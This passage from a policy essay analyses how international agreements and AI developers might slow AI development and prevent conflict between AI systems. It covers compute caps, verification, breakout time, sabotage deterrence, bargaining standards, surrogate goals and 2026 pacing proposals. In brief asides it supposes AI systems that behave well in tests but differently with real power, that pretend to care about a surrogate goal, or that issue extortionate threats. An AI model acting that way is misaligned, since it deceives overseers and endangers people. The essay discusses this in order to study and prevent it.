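At the tenfold rate, a violation that requires a 12 MW site today would need 1.2 MW next year. Governments could lower the cap to keep up, but each lower cap would cover more small sites, which are the hardest for inspectors to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of the system do.

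The rates are very uncertain. Companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and models can do better on tests than in real work. Older data also suggest slower progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models released from 2012 to 2023, in which the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

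A cap on computation might also slow the improvements in methods that weaken it, because some of them only help in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which AI capabilities eventually stop improving if computation stops growing, however good the methods become. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that larger training runs account for most recent progress in the most advanced models, but that the computation needed for more modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied. A cap may therefore delay new abilities quite well without stopping older ones, including any that are already dangerous, from needing less computation.

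Restricting research would slow the decline further, but inspectors would have to verify this restriction too. They could interview known researchers, but they could not easily rule out a secret programme at a military laboratory. If existing AI systems become good enough to do AI research, a state could run them on permitted chips to improve its methods.

### Proof and secrecy

Evidence that a country is complying with an agreement may also help its rivals. Inspectors who examine training code could copy it, and a list of data centres could be used to plan attacks on them. The MIRI draft acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks that because of this risk China currently cannot accept outside access to its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its training processes. It adds that the United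 States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through an international agreement when it could regulate at home.

Confirming that chips are switched off would reveal the least. Inspectors could do it without reading any code, but the owner would lose all use of the chips. If the chips stay on, the aim is to show inspectors whether the owner is complying without revealing the underlying information. A chip could prove which region it is in without giving its exact location. A sealed cluster could rerun part of a training run and report only whether the results matched. Some chips can already certify which program they are running while keeping it confidential, but when Ansari reviewed this technology in April 2026, it did not yet work across the many chips needed to train a leading model.

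Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. China might suspect an American device in its data centres of spying, while the United States might suspect a Chinese device of giving false readings. Baker and colleagues therefore propose using devices that both sides have examined. Much of the remaining research is on how to examine them well enough.

Military sites are the hardest case, because a state may have to open them even if they contain no AI chips. Barnett finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But counting missiles doesn't give an inspector the means to copy them, while an inspector with access to an AI model might be able to copy it, since the files of the leading downloadable models take up only about a terabyte. Because models are so easy to copy,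 a state also can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a forbidden one.

The rules that would do most to prevent s-risks may need the most intrusive checks. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. To enforce a limit on the number of possibly sentient copies, or a ban on preparing atrocities as threats, inspectors would have to examine everyday AI use at a very large number of sites. A cap on training is easier to verify, but it doesn't restrict the number of copies or the preparation of threats.

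### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that leaves an agreement needs to gain a decisive advantage. In nuclear diplomacy, the term usually refers to how quickly a state could produce enough material for a bomb. For AI, breakout time depends a great deal on whether the state still has its chips. A state without them would have to build new sites, which other governments would probably notice. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

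A state that already had its chips in place could move much faster. The MIRI draft would let owners keep their chips, so a government could switch a large site to forbidden training almost at once. By the calculation above, Colossus 2 could pass 10²⁷ operations in about eight days, while the Horinger site would need about 110. The United States could therefore break out much faster than China, at least if each used a single site of this kind. The draft's 12-month notice period would not help if a state left without giving notice.

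One large training run would not by itself give a state a decisive advantage. The state would still have to prepare and test the model, then turn it into military or economic power. Barnett and Scher list how long such steps would take among the open questions in their research agenda. Some might take years, especially if they involve building weapons or factories. But AI systems that could do research and planning might shorten many of them, and a state could do some of the preparation before it broke the agreement.

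Enforcement depends on whether other governments can detect a breach and respond before breakout is complete. If detection takes a month and agreeing on a response takes another, a breakout time of six weeks is too short. A short breakout time also recreates the danger of a sudden shift in power, since a rival might attack on the mere suspicion that forbidden training had resumed.

Governments could lengthen breakout time by changing how chips connect. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of about 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow ones to the outside. Each group could run a model that answers users' questions, but many groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections but would not need to read any code. Better methods for training across slow connections would gradually weaken this safeguard.

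### Chips and sanctions

The mildest serious penalty is to stop selling chips to the violator. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Ansari cites an assessment that these controls have been mostly successful, despite some smuggling through third countries. But the controls are hard to enforce. Avellar and Grunewald describe the responsible US agency as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would fully solve these problems.

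Cutting off chip sales also works better as a penalty against smaller countries than against the two main powers. A state that already has millions of chips can keep using them for years after sales stop. China is also less able to cut off the United States than the United States is to cut off China, so this penalty gives China little protection against American cheating.

Engineers have proposed chips that work at full speed only while their owner holds a valid licence. In one design, a chip drops to 1 per cent of its performance when the licence expires. This could stop a violator within days, but Ansari thinks the technology needs more research and that many states would refuse to let anyone else control the licences. They would have good reason, because whoever did could threaten to shut down another country's economy. Sharing control among several governments would reduce this danger,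 but so far this is only an idea.

Economic sanctions could help bring holdout countries into the agreement. Even if the United States and China both paused, Scher and colleagues expect that another party would catch up, probably in a couple of years. Sanctions could discourage that party before it built much. But they usually work slowly, so they would be a poor response to a great power that needed only weeks to break out of the agreement.

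### Threatened sabotage

Sabotaging the project would be a faster penalty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, sets out the reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control and endanger everyone. Both outcomes threaten its rivals, so they have reason to sabotage the project first, for example with cyberattacks. If every state expects its project to be sabotaged, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence.

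Unlike a treaty, deterrence requires little cooperation, but rivals have to know when a project is close to success. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats this requirement as the main weakness. A breakthrough in training methods, unlike a nuclear strike, may leave no visible sign. Barnett also points out that nobody knows in advance which level of capability is the point of no return.

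False alarms could be common even if intelligence is fairly good. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 projects are dangerous, and that agencies recognise 90% of these but also wrongly suspect 5% of the harmless ones. They would suspect 45 dangerous projects and about 48 harmless ones, so if they attacked every project they suspected, more than half of their attacks would hit harmless projects. If they waited for better evidence, they would make fewer mistakes, but they might act too late.

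Barnett and Scher also point out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage the work. A state that improved its defences for good reasons could appear to be preparing to break out of the agreement.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. If they are right, governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone endorses it, so it is more useful to ask how to make it less dangerous. This is a fair reply to people who simply dislike the threat of sabotage, but governments would still have difficulty knowing when to act.

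Enforcing the agreement by threat brings back part of the danger it was meant to remove. Two governments that disagree about whether a project is dangerous, or misjudge whether the other will really attack, could end up in an unintended war in which both sides are armed with AI. A victim that can't protect its data centres might threaten something its attacker values more, and the conflict could then begin to resemble the extortion that leads to agential s-risks. The danger would be greater if either side had committed itself in advance, for instance by letting software decide when to retaliate.

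Inspections make this less likely, because both sides can see the same evidence and agree beforehand on what counts as a violation. Sabotage is therefore less dangerous as a last resort within a verified agreement than as a substitute for one. Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be worried enough to enforce the rules. That worry would make their threats more credible, but would also make these leaders more likely to act on a false alarm.

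A government could instead threaten only to resume its own development, which is the sole punishment in Stafford and Trager's model. This threat is easy to believe and harms nobody directly, though carrying it out would restart the race. It deters cheating only if other states discover the violation early and have a realistic chance of catching up. China has far less computing power than the United States, so it would currently find it hard to deter the United States this way.

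## What could AI developers agree among themselves?

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so they could agree on some matters without waiting for a treaty, such as how their systems bargain with one another or how fast to develop new ones. In the second half of 2026, the public debate was mostly about speed, and company leaders made several concrete proposals. Bargaining got much less attention, although it bears more directly on the threats and wars that could lead to agential s-risks.

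### Choosing a common way to bargain

Torges worries that AI systems could fail to reach a deal because each applies a different standard of fairness. A system usually bargains well with opponents like those in its training. If two companies train their systems separately, the systems may learn incompatible ways of bargaining. Even two runs of the same training procedure can produce systems that clash, because each run starts from different random settings.

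The companies could adopt a common standard, but any standard may favour one of them. Torges compares their choice to a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. In the table below, A and B are companies, and the composers stand for two bargaining standards. A's payoff comes first. The numbers are illustrative, but as in Torges's version, Stravinsky gives the larger total payoff and Bach the more equal split.

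| | B adopts Bach | B adopts Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts Bach | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A adopts Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |

Once both companies have adopted the same standard, neither gains by switching alone, so cheating is less of a problem than in the prisoner's dilemma. The difficulty is choosing the standard. If the companies have to choose at the same time, without talking, the game has an equilibrium in which each picks its own favourite two times in three. They then end up with different standards five times in nine, and their average payoffs are 1.33 for A and 0.67 for B. Each company would do better than this even if both adopted its rival's favourite.

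The order of moves matters a great deal. If A releases a system that uses Stravinsky before B has decided, B gets a payoff of 1 by following and 0 by refusing, so it follows. Torges therefore thinks coordination is close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead, and in that case the leader may gain a decisive advantage anyway. In a close race, each developer may commit to a choice before seeing the other's.

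Repeated releases give the companies more chances to choose the same standard, but also a reason to hold out. B loses 1 point by refusing Stravinsky for one round, but if A then switches to Bach, B gains 1 point in every later round. The close race between the leading companies in late 2026 resembled this. Holding out does little harm while their systems negotiate supply contracts, but it could be disastrous if the companies still had no common standard when the systems controlled weapons.

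### Why agreement may be easier now

Torges expects today's developers to agree more easily than more capable AI systems would later, because the developers don't yet know which standard would favour them. Suppose each company thinks it has an even chance of ending up in A's position or B's. Stravinsky is then worth 2.5 to each company and Bach is worth 2, so both want Stravinsky and only have to tell each other. This holds as long as each company gives itself at least a one in three chance of ending up as A. Once the weaker company's estimate falls below that, it prefers Bach and the dispute returns.

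People may also be more willing to compromise than AI systems. Torges thinks they tend to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting the best possible share, and they often don't know what the best possible deals are. This gives them reason to look for any arrangement that works, whereas an AI system that could calculate every possible deal might hold out for the one that suited it best.

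The argument is plausible, but the opportunity may not last long. A company with much more computing power than its competitors can already guess that its systems will have a stronger bargaining position. Ignorance can also prevent an agreement, because a company that has never heard of the problem won't negotiate about it.

AI systems could still come to bargain in compatible ways without any agreement between developers. Companies might notice that their models bargain badly with a competitor's and adjust the next version, or they might all buy the same bargaining software from an outside supplier. Torges thinks the chances of success by trial and error depend on how fast and how smoothly AI develops, because companies can learn from failures only while failures are still harmless.

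### Compatible systems or one joint system

The developers could build a single system together instead of making separate systems compatible. Torges compares the two options mainly by their effect on conflict and by their transaction costs, which come from finding partners, negotiating terms and making sure everyone keeps to them.

| | Compatible systems | One joint system |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between the developers' systems | Less likely | Impossible if every developer takes part |
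| Racing | Can continue | Stops among the partners |
| Negotiation | Exact technical standards | Ownership, control and the system's goals |
| Running the agreement | Cheap | Expensive, because separate teams have to merge |
| Leaving the agreement | Easier | Harder |
| Adding more developers | Costs little | Costs rise quickly |

A joint system looks better for preventing conflict, since there is no opposing party to bargain with. Torges tends to favour it, especially in a close race, but he warns that it could speed up development and that its builders would have to settle their disagreements inside the project.

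Torges doubts that most AI developers would choose to build a single system together. He knows of no case in which rivals built one system instead of several to solve a coordination problem. Countries have joined forces for other reasons. Britain joined the American atomic bomb programme because it could not build a bomb alone, and NASA wanted partners for the International Space Station because it could not raise enough money at home. Torges would expect a joint AI project only from a small number of private developers who took the stakes very seriously.

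His claim that compatible systems need almost no enforcement is less convincing. It holds in Bach or Stravinsky, where a company that switches standards alone gets nothing. But a company might pretend to follow a standard while training its system to demand a little more. In the earlier example of two powers disputing 100 points, A could expect 45 from a war. If both sides had agreed to split the prize equally, B could secretly instruct its system to insist on 54. A's system would do slightly better by accepting 46 than by fighting, so B would profit from cheating. This is closer to the game of chicken. To prevent such cheating, the standard would have to include a punishment for excessive demands, but too harsh a punishment could start the conflict that the standard was supposed to prevent.

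### What a standard could contain

Nobody can simply copy a bargaining rule from one modern AI system into another, because the rule may exist only implicitly in what the system has learned. Torges therefore suggests that developers coordinate on things they can control:

- **Goals.** The systems could jointly pursue one measure of a good outcome that counts the interests of both sides. They would also need rules for recognising and punishing a system that departs from it.
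- **Procedures.** In a serious dispute, the systems could combine their descriptions of the situation by an agreed method and then apply an agreed rule for dividing the gains.
- **Instructions.** The people who approve or reject a model's behaviour during training could work from the same manual. Developers could also give their models common written guidelines for high-stakes bargaining.
- **Training environments.** Systems from different companies could practise against each other or meet in tournaments.
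- **Tests.** Each company could test a new system in a sealed environment against those its competitors have already released.

The tests seem easiest to start with, because companies don't have to agree on what is fair. Researchers already have models from different companies negotiate with each other, and they could add disputes in which one side can make threats. However, Torges warns that a duty to test against existing systems could make companies hurry to release first, because others would then have to adapt to their system. A model may also behave well in a test but differently when it has real power.

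Industry groups such as the Partnership on AI, or standards bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, could host the negotiations. Torges points out that such forums let parties link several issues, so a company that accepts an unfavourable bargaining standard could get something else in return.

### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Even with a common standard, some negotiations will probably fail, so it would help to make failure less terrible. One proposal, which Baumann helped develop, is to give a system a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what matters. For example, a developer could train its system to respond to a threat to delete a worthless file exactly as it would respond to a threat to cause mass suffering. Anyone who wants to extort something from the system can then threaten the file instead.

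In the earlier example, the threatener gained 50 if the target yielded, which happened one time in five, and otherwise lost 5 by carrying out the threat. Suppose the target counts the suffering as a loss of 100, and the threatener loses only 1 by deleting the file.

| | Threat to cause suffering | Threat to delete the file |
|---|---|---|
| Target yields (1 in 5) | Target −50, threatener +50 | Target −50, threatener +50 |
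| Target refuses (4 in 5) | Target −100, threatener −5 | Target 0, threatener −1 |
| Average | Target −90, threatener +6 | Target −10, threatener +9.2 |

The threatener prefers to threaten the file because carrying out that threat takes fewer resources. The target does far better by its original values, and nobody suffers when it refuses.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who study game theory and AI, call this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the original negotiation would have ended. In the example, a target that would have yielded still yields, and one that would have refused loses a file instead of 100 points. The improvement doesn't depend on the target yielding one time in five, and the two sides don't have to estimate those odds or agree on what settlement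 would be fair.

Two systems could apply the same idea to a war. They would negotiate as they would have anyway, but if they failed to agree, they would draw lots for the prize, as in Powell's argument, instead of fighting over it.

The hard part is getting them to negotiate as they otherwise would, because each side has a reason to demand more when failure would do less harm. A system with a surrogate goal might likewise work out that the file is worthless and stop making concessions to protect it. Its opponents would then go back to threatening suffering. They might threaten suffering from the start if they suspected that the system was only pretending to care about the file, so its developer would need a way to prove that it does care.

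Surrogate goals might also encourage extortion. A government that would never threaten to torture anyone might be willing to threaten a file. In the example, the target loses an average of 10 points for each threat to the file and 90 for each threat to cause suffering. The target would therefore lose more overall only if threats became more than nine times as common, and the potential victims would be better off either way. But a surrogate goal doesn't protect against an opponent that wants suffering for its own sake.

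Safe Pareto improvements don't fully remove the Bach or Stravinsky problem, because there may be several to choose from. For example, A would like to draw lots at odds of 60 to 40, while B might insist on even odds. But a company could adopt a surrogate goal without its competitors' consent, whereas a common bargaining standard needs everyone's cooperation.

### Early promises to slow down

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. It gave a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger. Torges thinks OpenAI added this "assist clause" to prevent a dangerous race, and sees it as a way to limit joint projects to cases where the race is close. But the clause left OpenAI to judge the other project's values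 and prospects, and in late 2026 OpenAI was still competing hard with Anthropic.

In July 2026 employees of several leading companies made a more cautious request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,171 signatures, asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories feared that AI would soon take over AI research and that its capabilities would then grow faster than people could understand or control them. They wanted companies and governments to be able to slow down if necessary, but didn't ask anyone to do so yet. They pointed out that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

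The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. This could be valuable if the race is a stag hunt, in which cooperation fails only through fear. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. *Pacing the Frontier* later grew to 1,386 signatures. In a later comment, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever said he thought the plan would work only if it was international and warned that a bad version could make things worse.

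### Anthropic's delay

Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines a law covering risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and control over the general pace of development. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

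He also announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

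The delay may be expensive for Anthropic and still do little to postpone dangerous AI. Using its model, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the large training run is on hold.

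Anthropic's other measure may have a larger effect if the company keeps it up. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model with waits of 14 and 60 days ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence).

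| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
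| | 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |

The estimates for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock, and the others from Lifland. They all depend on the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement is not independent evidence. But the reasoning is simple, because while researchers wait to use a new AI model, they keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

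Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about two days. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months for every new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even if the six waits simply added up, they would total only 84 days.

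Lifland supports the waiting periods and most of Amodei's legal proposals, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects that a slowdown within one country would not be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek a deal with China.

By giving up six weeks of its lead, a company could also show competitors that it means what it says, which might make them more willing to hold back too. If they use the time to catch up instead, the smaller lead leaves less room for caution later, as in the 2013 model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a related objection to Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry in both capability and safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Competitors may copy the safety practices, but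 they also speed up to match the capabilities.

### Limits on capability

On the day that news of Anthropic's delay appeared, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on AI capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that developers should decide how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman fear that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

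Such limits require a measure of capability that competitors can compare. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which indicates how well a pretrained model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's figures gave its competitors a clearer picture of its position.

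A limit on perplexity has an advantage over the caps on computation that governments might impose. Better pretraining methods make a computation cap less effective, but they also lower perplexity and so bring the developer closer to a perplexity limit. Mowshowitz quotes an employee of the evaluation organisation METR who prefers perplexity to computation for roughly this reason.

In early December, Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he objects to basing a limit on perplexity because it misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to write code and solve scientific problems, and perplexity doesn't depend on this stage. Kaplan adds that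 developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Some evidence indicates how much progress would continue under such a limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If this held for the leading companies, progress that now takes 12 months would take about 23 under a fixed limit, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to them. Once they could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into everything else, so progress might slow less than this.

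A shift towards reinforcement learning could also affect s-risks, depending on what companies reward. Rewarding systems for beating opponents could teach them spite. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming is less concerning, and companies could also use reinforcement learning to teach their systems to cooperate.

### Regulatory capture and antitrust

Critics accuse companies that ask for rules of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this accusation about Amodei's November plan. In September, Karpf had already pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A general slowdown could help the leader keep its position, and compulsory tests cost a small company a larger share of its income than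 they cost a big one.

Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit the accusation. A waiting period for models much more capable than earlier ones would mostly restrict the leaders. Mowshowitz quotes him as opposing a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules, and as wanting companies to remain liable for the harm they cause. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would probably ask for the opposite. But good intentions would not make voluntary commitments reliable. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that bank inspectors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, which Anthropic's evaluators cannot do.

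The same weakness affects an accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in September. The companies made commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

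A binding agreement among the companies might be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to release better models more slowly could look like such a limit. A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Agreements to hold back technology can also break European law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required.

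These cases give company lawyers a reason to advise against an agreement to prevent an AI catastrophe, though they don't prove that a court would strike one down. Competition authorities often allow technical standards, so an agreement on compatible bargaining is probably legally safer than one on pace. A joint system could require a merger, which the authorities would have to review.

Companies can avoid the antitrust problem by each adopting the common limits separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. But a company that can't rely on its competitors to do the same has less reason to hold back. A government could remove the legal obstacle by ordering all of them to slow down or by exempting a safety agreement from antitrust law. This gives companies a good reason to ask for regulation even if they don't want to capture it.

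### Would slower development prevent conflict between AI systems?

None of the 2026 proposals directly addresses the failures that concern Torges. The employees' letter is about the risk that people will lose understanding and control of AI. None of Amodei's five elements covers how one company's system should bargain with another's, and OpenAI's limits are based on how AI systems compare with people, not with each other. A company could respect every limit and still release a system that made extreme threats on its owner's orders.

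Slower development could help indirectly, because companies would have more time to notice and correct incompatible habits. But a common limit on capability could leave several companies with systems of roughly equal strength, and those systems would then have to bargain with each other. If the companies had no bargaining standard by then, the limit would have preserved the situation in which Torges expects trouble.

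Companies could use the waiting periods to work on such a standard. During the 14 or 60 days in which a company keeps a new model out of its capabilities research, evaluators could have the model negotiate with other companies' released models, including in disputes where either side can make threats. These tests would take far less time than the wait, and the companies would only have to share the results, without first agreeing on a standard.

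## Has arms control ever stopped states from building what they wanted?

In 1986 the political scientist Ted Greenwood reviewed the nuclear agreements of the Cold War and concluded that none had "inhibited technological change that the United States both actually wanted to pursue" when it signed and was able to pursue while the agreement lasted. Tomasik quotes this finding in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay as a sign that arms control has changed little. Greenwood allowed for one possible exception, the SALT II agreement of 1979, which may have held back Soviet programmes by limiting the number of separately aimed warheads on each existing missile.

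The finding is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty on AI, because the United States and China both want advanced AI and can build it. Péczeli (2024), writing in *The Washington Quarterly* about AI and other new military technologies, similarly concludes that arms control can manage the competition but not limit development.

However, the answer depends a lot on what "wanted" means. If a treaty gets two states out of a prisoner's dilemma, it may look afterwards as if neither government ever wanted the weapon much. Greenwood was also judging new technology, not the number of weapons or their use, and some of the most ambitious treaties came after 1986.

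### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, lists nine nuclear-armed states. Five of them had tested a bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and Israel probably had one too. India, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since then. South Africa also built six bombs, but dismantled them and signed the treaty in 1991.

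The treaty doesn't explain the whole gap between forecast and outcome. Forecasts at the time were based largely on which countries would be able to build a bomb, and several of those countries never decided to build one. West Germany and Japan had American protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop the weapons programmes they had started, and it could have done so without a treaty because both relied on it for defence. The treaty probably made such pressure easier to apply, since members accept inspections and a member that builds a bomb breaks a promise to nearly every other country. But inspectors didn't find Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

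The countries that already had nuclear weapons gave up much less. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026, but mostly because the United States and Russia needed fewer after the Cold War. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again as dismantling slows and deployment of new weapons speeds up. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the May conference ended in deadlock over Iran, and that the 2015 and 2022 conferences each failed over a single regional issue. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

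This suggests that an AI treaty could do more to keep other countries from starting than to make the United States and China stop.

### The INF Treaty

The best counterexample to Greenwood's finding came a year after he published it. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, and each side had inspected the other's bases. Some of the American missiles had been in Europe for only a few years.

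Greenwood called the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty arguably more significant than earlier agreements, but pointed out that it stopped one application of a known technology rather than technological development. Both sides could still put similar missiles on ships and aircraft, and could keep the warheads.

Many of the missiles might have been scrapped anyway when the Cold War ended, so what happened after the treaty is better evidence of its effect. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, having accused Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. By then its main concern was China, which had never been a party to the treaty and had built many missiles of this kind. So, at least in its last years, the treaty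 probably kept the American armed forces from building missiles they wanted and could have built.

This shows that a treaty can keep restraining a government after the government's wishes have changed. Strictly speaking, that doesn't contradict Greenwood, who asked what the United States wanted when it signed. But the finding is a reason to negotiate limits on AI early, before governments know exactly what they would be giving up.

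### Biological weapons and poison gas

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned a whole class of weapons since 1975, changed little for the United States, because President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped run it, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

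So one superpower did what it had already decided to do, and the other broke its promise. The convention may still have discouraged other countries. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, credited it with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years, but added that it has no way to verify compliance. Without verification, it is hard to tell how much of the apparent restraint is real.

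Even without inspectors, though, states have sometimes held back from using a weapon. *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Klare, 2020) recounts how Germany's use of gas in the First World War provoked public outrage and led to efforts to ban such weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its production, and it had no system of verification. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other's armies. The United States held back too, and because it didn't ratify the protocol until 1975, legal obligation can't explain its restraint.

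Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, think fear of retaliation was the main reason the European powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in World War II. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had declared that the 1925 Geneva Protocol would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. Nazi Germany used gas extensively, but never against a power that could respond in kind. Gas still had military value, because even the threat of it forces soldiers into masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim.

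Fear of retaliation could enforce the ban on using gas without inspectors because soldiers know when they are being attacked with it. Other states may not know about weapons being developed in a secret laboratory. In this respect, a ban on training a certain kind of AI system would be more like the ban on biological weapons than the ban on using gas.

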